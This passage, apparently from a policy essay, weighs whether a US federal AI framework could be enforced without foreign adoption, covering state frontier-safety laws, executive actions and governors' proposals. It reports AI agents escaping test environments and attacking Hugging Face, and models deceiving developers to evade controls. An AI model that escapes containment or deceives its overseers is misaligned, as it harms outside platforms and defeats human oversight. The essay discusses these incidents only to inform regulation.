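# Could a US federal AI framework be enforced if other countries do not adopt the same rules?

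## What American law requires now, and what the question asks

The United States governs artificial intelligence through state laws, presidential orders and voluntary agreements with companies. Congress has passed no general AI statute. Governors of both parties, some heads of AI companies and many members of Congress want national rules for the most advanced systems. Opponents argue that rules stricter than those abroad would slow American developers but not their foreign competitors, and that foreign models would escape the rules anyway. The strength of these objections depends on what a federal law would require and whom it would cover. Existing American law gives a fairly good idea of both.

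### The terms

A *federal framework* means one set of national rules for AI made by Congress, whether it replaces state laws or sits beside them. *Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets states go further. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious accident, a state could still demand a report within 72 hours. A federal "ceiling" would displace the state's 72-hour rule. Congress has already considered an extreme form of ceiling, a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them.

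A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and its maker is a frontier developer. That definition is too loose for a statute, so legislators use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training computation above which a law's duties apply. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high thresholds in American bills to a 2023 order by President Biden.

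A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can tell before training begins whether the law will apply. But computation is a proxy for a model's ability, and may be a poor one. If the threshold is too high, dangerous models escape the law, and *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) warns that setting it too low burdens relatively benign models.

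A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model* and run or modify it without the maker's help. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, so it can refuse a customer or withdraw the product. Once a company releases the weights for download, it loses that control, and a court order against it would not recall the copies.

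### Federal action from 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025. He then issued his own order, which aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

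In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) counts two failed attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws before the spring of 2026.

With Congress unwilling, the White House tried other means. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also raised the possibility of limiting federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. The order exempted some kinds of state law, including those on child safety. It could not repeal state laws, which stand until a court strikes them down or Congress displaces them. It also directed officials to draft legislative recommendations, which the White House published in March 2026.

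That document, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, covers seven areas, including child protection, copyright, and workforce training. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* describes what it would mean for the states. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, their power over where data centers go, and the rules for their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, on the ground that it concerns interstate commerce and national security. They also could not penalize developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models.

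The framework would replace the state rules with rather little about frontier models. It would rely on existing regulators in each sector and create no new federal body to write AI rules. According to the association, the closest the framework comes to a frontier safety measure is a call for national security agencies to have the technical capacity to evaluate advanced systems. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a less sweeping proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, which would displace state laws for only three years.

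Events in the spring of 2026 tested the administration's preference for light regulation. In April the AI company Anthropic released a model called Mythos to a restricted set of users, after reports that it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly explored government review of the most capable models before release. The order that Trump signed on June 2 made such review voluntary, asking companies for early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the review period had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier version to 30. Ten days after the order, the government issued an export control directive that cut off non-US citizens from Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Without an AI statute, the government had to use trade law to bind a frontier developer.

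On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company is to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check whether they work, and form a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against unintended access to computer systems. Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the whole effort.

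Trump called the accord "morally binding", but a company that ignored it would break no law, and the signers had already taken or promised some of its steps. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The terms seem to support that objection, but the signers accepted outside audits in principle, which makes it harder for them to argue later that an audit requirement is unworkable. The accord also allows for legislation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

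Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith, Klaassen and Klonick (2026) expect that the result could bring a federal AI standard. But Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress needs two thirds of each chamber to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the veto as a reason to expect light rules or none. Any federal framework before January 2029 will therefore need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

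Federal law currently regulates only some aspects of AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. The Federal Trade Commission can use its ordinary consumer protection powers to pursue companies that make false claims about their AI products. Neither the Act nor these powers require frontier developers to test their models or disclose the results.

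### The state frontier laws

California, New York and Illinois have filled part of that gap. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required safety tests and the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a much lighter law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315.

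The three laws share most of their definitions. Each covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates. According to KPMG's comparison, *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), only a few companies may meet both thresholds today, though the number could rise quickly by 2030.

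The laws are about "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.
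- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces these risks. It must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models. It must also report "critical safety incidents", such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model that deceives its developer in order to get around controls. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours. All three laws forbid materially false statements about risk or compliance, and in all three states the attorney general enforces the law through civil suits. The main differences are these:

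| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |
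| Mandatory yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

The New York column includes the amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature agreed to make to the law. KPMG still listed those amendments as pending in August 2026, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats them as enacted.

These laws are modest. None of them sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back; each developer sets its own risk thresholds in its own framework. The largest penalty for a repeat violation, $3 million, is 0.6 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred certain releases outright, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025), and it carried penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million.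 Both provisions were dropped in negotiations with Hochul. Mandatory outside review was added to and removed from the California and New York bills before Illinois adopted it. CSIS finds that the most demanding state bills failed and that the ones that became law resemble what the industry already does.

There is a respectable case for starting with transparency. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices and gives the state some power to check what they report. Later rules can then rest on better information. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws for the generally pro-market American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey also considers mandated transparency the right starting point for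 a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. California went further on verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which lay out a system for independent audits of AI.

The scope of the state laws is directly relevant to a federal law. They apply to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly within the state, including models from foreign developers. The only developers that KPMG lists as exempt are universities engaged in academic research and a New York research consortium.

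Second, the laws allow for federal rules. A developer may follow a federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and Illinois also requires that the federal standard include comparable audits. Davis Wright Tremaine already calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers are unlikely to build different models for different states. OpenAI has endorsed this route to national rules under the name "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

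### Four questions in one

Whether the United States could enforce a federal AI framework on its own is four separate questions, and people who disagree are often answering different ones.

Foreign law has little effect on whether the federal government can enforce its rules against developers in the United States, unless a developer moves abroad to escape them. These companies have offices, staff, bank accounts and data centers within reach of American courts. The harder problem for an agency would be determining whether a company had really followed its own safety plan, because the company understands its system far better than the agency does.

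*Can a federal framework apply the same rules to foreign models that people use in the United States?* A market-access condition is a rule that anyone, domestic or foreign, must meet to sell or operate in a country, and the state laws are already written this way. A foreign company that sells subscriptions to American businesses could lose that revenue if it refuses to comply. But when an American user downloads an open-weight model, there may be no seller to fine.

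*How much would American developers lose by obeying rules their rivals don't face?* The competitiveness argument is the claim that rules stricter than those abroad make American developers lose their lead and so do more harm than good. This can't be settled in general, because it depends on the rule and on the size of the existing lead. A duty to publish a safety plan and a six-month wait before release are both stricter than no rule, but the first takes only some staff time, while the second could make a company lose its place in a fast-moving market. A delay of a few weeks matters little to a developer that is a year ahead but a great deal to one that is a month ahead.

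*Do the rules still reduce risk if models abroad escape them?* The case for acting alone ultimately depends on the answer, which probably differs among the three kinds of catastrophe in the state laws. If the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, safeguards on an American model reduce the risk from that model, whatever happens in other countries. If the danger is a person who wants help with a biological weapon, that person will look for the least guarded model that is good enough. Safeguards on the American model achieve much less if a foreign open-weight model will do, but they still delay misuse roughly until the unguarded models catch up.

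## The case for national rules, and what the governors propose

Supporters of a federal law argue that it would make Americans safer even if no other country followed. Governors and state attorneys general made that argument in the fall of 2026, after a summer of alarming incidents. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California, refers to dozens of recent cases in which models left test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

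### Why act before other countries do

On September 24, the attorneys general of about two dozen states wrote to congressional leaders, warning that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security" (ABC News, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*, 2026). Banks, power grids and computer networks cross state lines, so no state can protect them alone. Rubio-Licht (2026) writes in *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* that without a federal framework, regulation stops at the state border.

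That is only partly true of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. A developer in Texas that deploys a frontier model in California has to comply with California's law. But the laws don't cover a model that a company trains and tests entirely in a state with no such law. If that model escaped during testing, it could attack a server in New York as easily as a local one, and New York would have had no right to ask beforehand how the company was containing it.

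States can still sue after an attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, a claim more common in cases about firearms and opioids. Tess Vartanian of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that both claims rest on "novel, untested legal arguments". Vartanian wants rules on testing, incident reports and outside audits that could prevent the next attack, whatever the courts decide. OpenAI objected that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". If every major lab has identified the same challenge, that is also a fair argument for a rule that binds them all.

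Some of the work belongs to the federal government under any view of states' rights. "There are simply elements that have to happen on a national level," Governor Abigail Spanberger of Virginia said in September, according to Newsroom America's *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026). The Constitution supports her on foreign affairs, since states cannot make treaties and Congress controls trade with other countries. The intelligence agencies, which are best placed to learn what a foreign developer is doing, answer to the president.

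This argument shows that the federal government has to handle the foreign side of the problem. It doesn't quite show that Congress must pass a new law, since the president already has many of the necessary powers. Trump makes this point in a post quoted in KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*: "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The export control directive on Anthropic's models in June 2026 suggests that he is partly right. But a new president can revoke a predecessor's orders, as Trump did with Biden's, while a statute would stay in force.

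One national standard should also cost less to follow than fifty. Trump's order of December 2025 made this argument, according to the National Governors Association, linking differing state laws to compliance burdens and slower innovation. For frontier developers, the saving would probably be small today. Only three states have frontier laws, their duties largely match, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours meets the ordinary deadline in all three. The saving would grow if state laws diverged, as they might if California adopts what Newsom proposed in November. But Congress would have to stop states from adding to the federal standard, which the governors who want national rules mostly oppose.

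A federal law would apply to most of the leading developers, because they are American. All the companies that signed the September accord at the White House have their headquarters in the United States, and Google DeepMind, though based in London, has an American parent. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind have called for a global slowdown in AI development, KSL reports. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others. A federal law could remove the fear of losing them to American rivals, but not to Chinese ones. This argument is strongest for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, because the most capable models probably pose the greatest risk and American companies make most of them.

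Supporters also hope that other countries will follow. When the attorneys general wrote to ask for federal oversight, they also asked for international cooperation to pace the advance of AI. The two requests fit together because American diplomats could hardly ask China to accept audits that no American company has to accept. Opponents might argue that a country that binds itself first has less to offer in a negotiation. That is a reasonable worry about a limit on development, which the United States could trade for a similar limit elsewhere, but a weaker objection to audits and incident reports, which are useful at home even if no other country adopts them.

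### What governors asked for in September

In an open letter published on September 14, Governor Spencer Cox of Utah, a Republican, asked Congress for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns and independent evaluations of the most advanced models. He also wanted the country to block sales of key components to China, and he asked AI companies to "ensure model capability does not outpace controllability". Cox said he was not calling for a moratorium or for "shutting things down". He found Congress's response embarrassing.

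The domestic part of Cox's list is very close to SB 315, which Illinois had enacted two months earlier under Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat. Cox, a conservative, was thus asking Congress for roughly the duties that a liberal state had just adopted. The two arrived at these duties separately, which is better evidence of bipartisan agreement than any joint statement. Illinois was also among five states whose governors issued executive orders or took other steps on AI in September, according to *Wes Moore forms bipartisan governors group on AI, citing federal inaction* (Sloan, 2026).

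Cox's letter put him at odds with Trump, the leader of his own party. Trump wrote the same day that AI needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, and that only China benefited from the campaign against AI. Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that the companies were primarily responsible for safety.

Spanberger, a Democrat, wrote to Johnson and other congressional leaders a week later. Her concerns were broader than Cox's and included jobs, data privacy, cybersecurity and AI's use of resources, a pressing matter in Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state. She asked Congress to "create rules of the road" and compared AI with the defense, space and airline industries, which the federal government has long regulated. She had already set up a state task force on AI and a set of rules for data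 centers, and she wanted Congress to add to that work rather than replace it because, she said, Virginia could do only part of the job.

On October 1, Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, a Democrat who chairs the National Governors Association, announced that he would form a bipartisan group of governors to develop a framework. Two days earlier, Trump had signed his voluntary accord with AI executives at a meeting that Moore dismissed as a "billionaire boys club". Moore told Sloan that the White House and Congress had "a unique leadership role", but that without that leadership "the governors cannot just sit on our hands".

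### The principles of November 22

The group published its principles seven weeks later. According to the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026), four governors led the work: Democrats Moore and Josh Stein of North Carolina, and Republicans Cox and Mike Braun of Indiana. They called themselves the Governors Council to Secure American AI Dominance, which suggests that they, like their opponents, want to keep the country ahead. They want to make state rules more consistent and to inform the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

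*'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026) identifies six principles. Under the most important one, the federal government would handle the national and international risks that arise in AI development, while states could still protect their residents and regulate the use of AI in the areas they already govern.

The White House framework of March 2026 draws a similar line between federal and state authority. The Great American AI Act, the House bill that grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's draft, would also do so for three years. The governors want Washington to impose safety duties on developers in the areas it takes over, whereas the White House framework proposes little for those areas.

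The governors want the federal government to lead on national security, infrastructure and international cooperation, according to Charles (2026) in *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI*, an article for the conservative website Townhall. Together with the duty to address "international risks", this would make Washington responsible for threats that begin in other countries. Neither statement describes a means of enforcement. Washington could try to negotiate a treaty, restrict trade or set conditions for foreign products sold in the United States. A developer in China could ignore some of these measures more easily than others.

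The governors respond to concerns about foreign competition by arguing that public distrust would itself cause the United States to fall behind. Charles quotes their claim that the country will not win the technological race "if the public does not have faith in its safety" or expect to benefit. There is some evidence for this. Frontier AI needs data centers, and Sloan reports that they have become broadly unpopular, with Republican governors including Cox and Greg Abbott of Texas cracking down on their development. It is less clear whether safety rules would restore support, since auditing an AI model would not address objections to a data center's noise or electricity use.

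The plan also calls for independent safety reviews of advanced models and would require developers to report serious security breaches and safety incidents. A review could be an evaluation, which tests the model itself, for example by checking whether it will help a user attack a computer network, or an audit, which checks whether the company followed its safety plan. A company with a weak safety plan could pass an audit and still release a dangerous model, so a federal law that required only audits would also need to set a minimum standard for safety plans.

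Safeguards should match credible, evidence-based risks, and governments should review them regularly as the technology changes. Almost anyone can accept the first principle, including a skeptic who thinks no one has shown that catastrophe is a credible risk. The call for regular review is more substantive. Moore told Sloan that parts of the AI order he signed in 2024 are "antiquated now", after only two years. A federal law would be harder to update than a governor's order, so Congress would have to either let an agency revise the details or give the law an expiry date.

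The remaining principles deal with economic effects. The governors want policies that advance innovation and protect the public, as well as help for workers facing disruption. They also want federal and state rules that do not duplicate or contradict each other, and that do not favor large companies or keep small ones out of the market. The concern about small firms is real, because a company with ten employees may have to write much the same safety report as one with ten thousand. Existing state laws address this with their revenue threshold.

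Revenue is an imperfect measure of an AI company's size, however, because a company could raise billions of dollars from investors and train a frontier model before it sold anything. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier AI, agrees with a recommendation in California's November report to count a company as a large developer if it invests enough in AI research, whatever its revenue. That would cover such companies without burdening small firms.

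### California's proposal

Newsom went further than the other governors. He released his proposal in Washington on November 18, four days before the association published its principles. California's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from four outside experts, among them Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. They recommend four main changes:

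- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Under SB 53 each large developer writes its own.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. California has already passed a law on independent verification organizations, private bodies that audit developers' safety practices with the government's approval.
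- Companies would have to develop ways to contain and shut down their models, which outsiders would verify. In an emergency the state could order an immediate shutdown.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects reactions that are, as one would expect, favorable, but several come from specialists who discuss specific provisions. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, notes that the report calls for mandatory "embedded evaluators", outside assessors who work inside a developer. He adds that the state could order a company to correct a problem, a power it might use more often than a shutdown. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI praises the section on verification organizations but observes that it leaves open who would choose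 and pay them. If a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, so the scheme's value may depend on how legislators answer that question.

Bullock also describes the report as banning recursive self-improvement, while Newsom's office refers to the authority to cap it. A ban would stop the work at once, but a state with the authority to impose a cap could set it high or never use it.

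None of this is law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Becerra's list omits the cap on recursive self-improvement, though he says he will "calibrate further" where the evidence warrants it.

The cap is also the part of the plan most exposed to foreign competition. A company can keep training its next model while it undergoes an audit. But if a cap stopped American developers from using AI to build better AI, a foreign developer that carried on could gain ground every month. The shutdown power would work on a model that runs on its developer's own servers, but not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

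Newsom told reporters that the plan was "a template for how we should be doing it federally as well", Rubio-Licht reports. He asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026).

### Floor or ceiling

Governors can want a federal law and still oppose one that displaces their own. Republican governors were the first to resist. In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws, 17 of them wrote to their party's leaders in Congress, Thune and Johnson, to warn against preempting their states' protections, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Later that year, Cox, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed Trump's plan to challenge state laws by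 executive order. Democratic governors were comparatively quiet at the time.

Their most practical reason is that they fear giving up state laws for too little in return. The 2025 ban offered states nothing in exchange, and the White House framework offers little more on frontier safety. A governor who agreed to a ceiling before seeing the federal rules could end up with weaker protection than the state had before. This explains why the governors on the council did not reject preemption altogether. Stanciuc reports that they urged Congress to be careful about overriding state laws and to work with states on national standards. Charles adds that governors will judge any attempt to preempt state laws against the association's standing principles on federalism.

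States also regard their laws as useful experiments. NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, from an association of state technology officials and other state and local bodies, cites the hearings and careful drafting behind bipartisan state laws on children, fraud and privacy. The signers warned that Trump's order could weaken protections and lead to costly litigation. They proposed a working group of federal, state and local officials to identify state ideas that could inform national policy. The frontier laws support their view, since California began with transparency and Illinois added mandatory audits, and Congress can compare the two before it chooses.

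Supporters of a ceiling also have a good argument, and Newsom's proposal strengthens it. Developers are unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone. If California capped recursive self-improvement, it could slow several of the country's leading developers, and voters in Ohio would have had no say. A decision that affects national security and foreign trade this much belongs with the national government. The governors' own principles support this, since they make the federal government responsible for national risks that arise in development.

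A floor also makes it harder to estimate how much American rules would burden developers. Opponents who worry about foreign competitors have to consider the strictest rule anywhere in the country, and under a floor any state could pass a stricter one. Even if Congress adopted a light standard that hardly slowed anyone, a single state could add a six-month wait before release.

The state frontier laws already accept an equally strict federal rule on incident reporting. Congress could apply the same idea to preemption and displace state rules on frontier development only where a federal rule of similar strength replaces them. States would keep their laws on the use of AI. California would lose the power to set stricter development rules on its own, and the White House would have to accept binding federal rules. But governors would avoid the trade they fear most, giving up state rules for weaker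 federal ones, and developers would have one set of rules for building models.

### Whether governors know enough

A different objection, in the headline of Charles's article, is that governors admit they don't understand AI but demand a say in regulating it anyway. The article includes a social media post by the commentator Ahmad Shah Mohibi, who writes that all four conceded that, in their view, government knows too little about AI to regulate it. On this view, officials who cannot explain a technology are likely to write rules that miss the danger or prohibit something harmless.

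Cox had already replied in September. He conceded that government often gets such matters wrong, but added that "we should be at the table working together". This modest claim doesn't depend on governors being experts. The objection also applies to Congress and the White House, so it doesn't help decide which level of government should act. If it were a reason not to regulate at all, the companies would be left to judge their own safety, which Becerra's supporters and Newsom's advisers regard as the problem.

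How much expertise officials need depends on the rule. State officials don't need to know how a neural network works to require a company to report an attack within 72 hours, and they will learn something from the reports. Outside evaluators can supply technical knowledge that a governor's office lacks. Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised on California's report, complains that there is "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches to employees" at a frontier developer than of its models. But no one has a test for a safe frontier model that is as settled as a health inspector's standards for a safe kitchen.

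The objection is therefore strongest against the boldest parts of Newsom's plan. An official considering an emergency shutdown may have only hours to decide whether a model is dangerous, while the company that built it holds much of the evidence. A mistaken shutdown could cut off hospitals or businesses that rely on the model. To cap recursive self-improvement, the state would have to decide how much of a model's design AI may do before the work counts as self-improvement, then find out how much AI is doing inside each company. Embedded evaluators could help with both the shutdown decision and the cap, which is a reason to put them in place before giving the state either power.

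## The case that stricter American rules would help foreign developers

In Washington, the usual objection to binding rules for AI developers is that China would gain from them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

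A moratorium is an easy target, and the governors who want national rules have not asked for one. To count against audits, testing and waiting periods as well, the competitiveness argument needs four premises:

1. Strict rules slow the developers that have to obey them.
2. Foreign rivals will not slow down to match.
3. A country that loses its lead in AI does not get it back.
4. Losing the lead would cost the United States more than the harm that the rules prevent.

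Someone can accept all four and still believe that AI is dangerous. A model that can break into a power grid's computers can also find the weaknesses that need fixing, so the country that has it first can defend itself first. If a less careful rival gets there first, Americans face the danger anyway and have less say in how to handle it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reasoned this way before Congress in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI, but also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries.

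The same rule can delay one developer far more than another. On September 29, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. If a company already spends six weeks testing a finished model, the board could do its work during that time, and the rule would add very little delay. A company that would otherwise release the model after a week would have to wait more than five weeks longer. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he objected to the board's powers and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China.

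The claim that rivals will not slow down is plausible, at least for rules that cause long delays. China has AI rules of its own, but an American statute does not bind a laboratory in Beijing that has no American customers. The claim that a lost lead cannot be regained is less obvious, since companies overtake each other in most industries. It rests mainly on the possibility that AI will soon do much of the work of building better AI. A developer whose models speed up its own research could then turn a lead of a few months into a much longer one.

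### Who makes the argument

Trump makes this case in the broadest terms. On September 13 he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that the United States was "leading by a lot" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). The next day he wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world or destroying humanity was a hoax. If he is right about that, rules against such catastrophes would prevent no harm, and no burden they imposed would be justified. His claim of a large lead supports the case less, because a country that far ahead is in the best position to accept a short delay.

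Trump's position may be softer than his posts suggest. In the September 13 remarks, he also said "we can put guardrails", then complained of "negative forces" raising things that he said won't happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Senate Majority Leader John Thune, who spoke with him privately, thinks Trump is "not really dug in" and is reacting partly to "paranoia and noise" (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*).

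Thune himself accepts that the country is in a race with China and wants a "light touch", but he said of frontier models that "guardrails there make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He has been working on a bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that would require frontier developers to report serious risks and plan how to deal with them, but would let them choose whether to submit a model for testing before release. Thune told Kight that Democrats want to make the testing mandatory and that one of them, Maria Cantwell, wants the Commerce Department to have the power to write AI rules. He worries that this would give the executive branch too much control. So he and the Democrats agree on reports and safety plans, which take little time, but disagree on whether to require testing before release, which could take weeks.

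Vice President JD Vance has also softened his opposition to AI regulation a little. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also told European governments not to work with authoritarian regimes that use AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance. In September 2026, he said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly". But he found it odd that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, which he said felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

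In November, Amodei proposed a federal law with mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. David Sacks, who was the White House AI czar until March 2026 and co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks wrote that large labs can absorb such fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the costs would be too high for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

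Sacks and Trump are making different complaints. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Sacks thinks those leaders would profit from it. Both could be partly right, since a rule might hurt every American developer but the small ones most. But regulatory capture mainly affects which American companies win, and Congress can limit it by exempting small developers, as the state frontier laws do. The exemption carries its own risk, since safety advocates have long warned that people can download and customize smaller models until few guardrails remain.

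Sacks would rely on product liability, the law under which people can sue the maker of a defective product. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down, but that they should stop asking for an approval process or for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability has the advantage of not delaying releases, but it is a poor protection against catastrophe because no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. It is also unclear why a company should slow down voluntarily, as Sacks advises, if a country should not slow down unless its rivals do, as the competitiveness argument holds.

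The investor Marc Andreessen made a different argument to the National Governors Association at one of its winter meetings. He distinguished rules on the technology, such as limits on who may buy chips or download software, from rules on its uses. If AI makes it easier to plan a bank robbery, he said, "bank robbery is already illegal". The association's *Governors Discuss Artificial Intelligence Risks and Regulatory Priorities* reports his argument that laws on use address the actual harm without "choking off the technology itself".

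Laws on how people use AI are the most attractive alternative for anyone who worries about foreign competition. A law against fraud, for example, applies equally to a criminal with an American model and one with a Chinese model, so it gives neither developer an edge. But these laws cover only what users do, and no customer asked OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Only a rule on how developers test and contain their models could have required precautions beforehand. Cox has since asked Congress for rules of roughly that kind.

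Some people who cite foreign competition want a federal law. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (January 2026) asked Congress to displace certain state AI laws for a limited time. The signers wrote that differing state rules put the country at a disadvantage against global competitors, and that startups suffer most because large firms can absorb the costs. They did not want to leave AI unregulated, they wrote, and the pause would give Congress time to develop a national framework. One moderate federal standard would answer most of their complaint, which is about having many sets of rules.

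### How OpenAI and Google changed their positions

In March 2025, the largest American developers made the competitiveness argument in response to a White House request for advice on an AI action plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and claimed that state rules could weaken both competitiveness and national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government. Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models.

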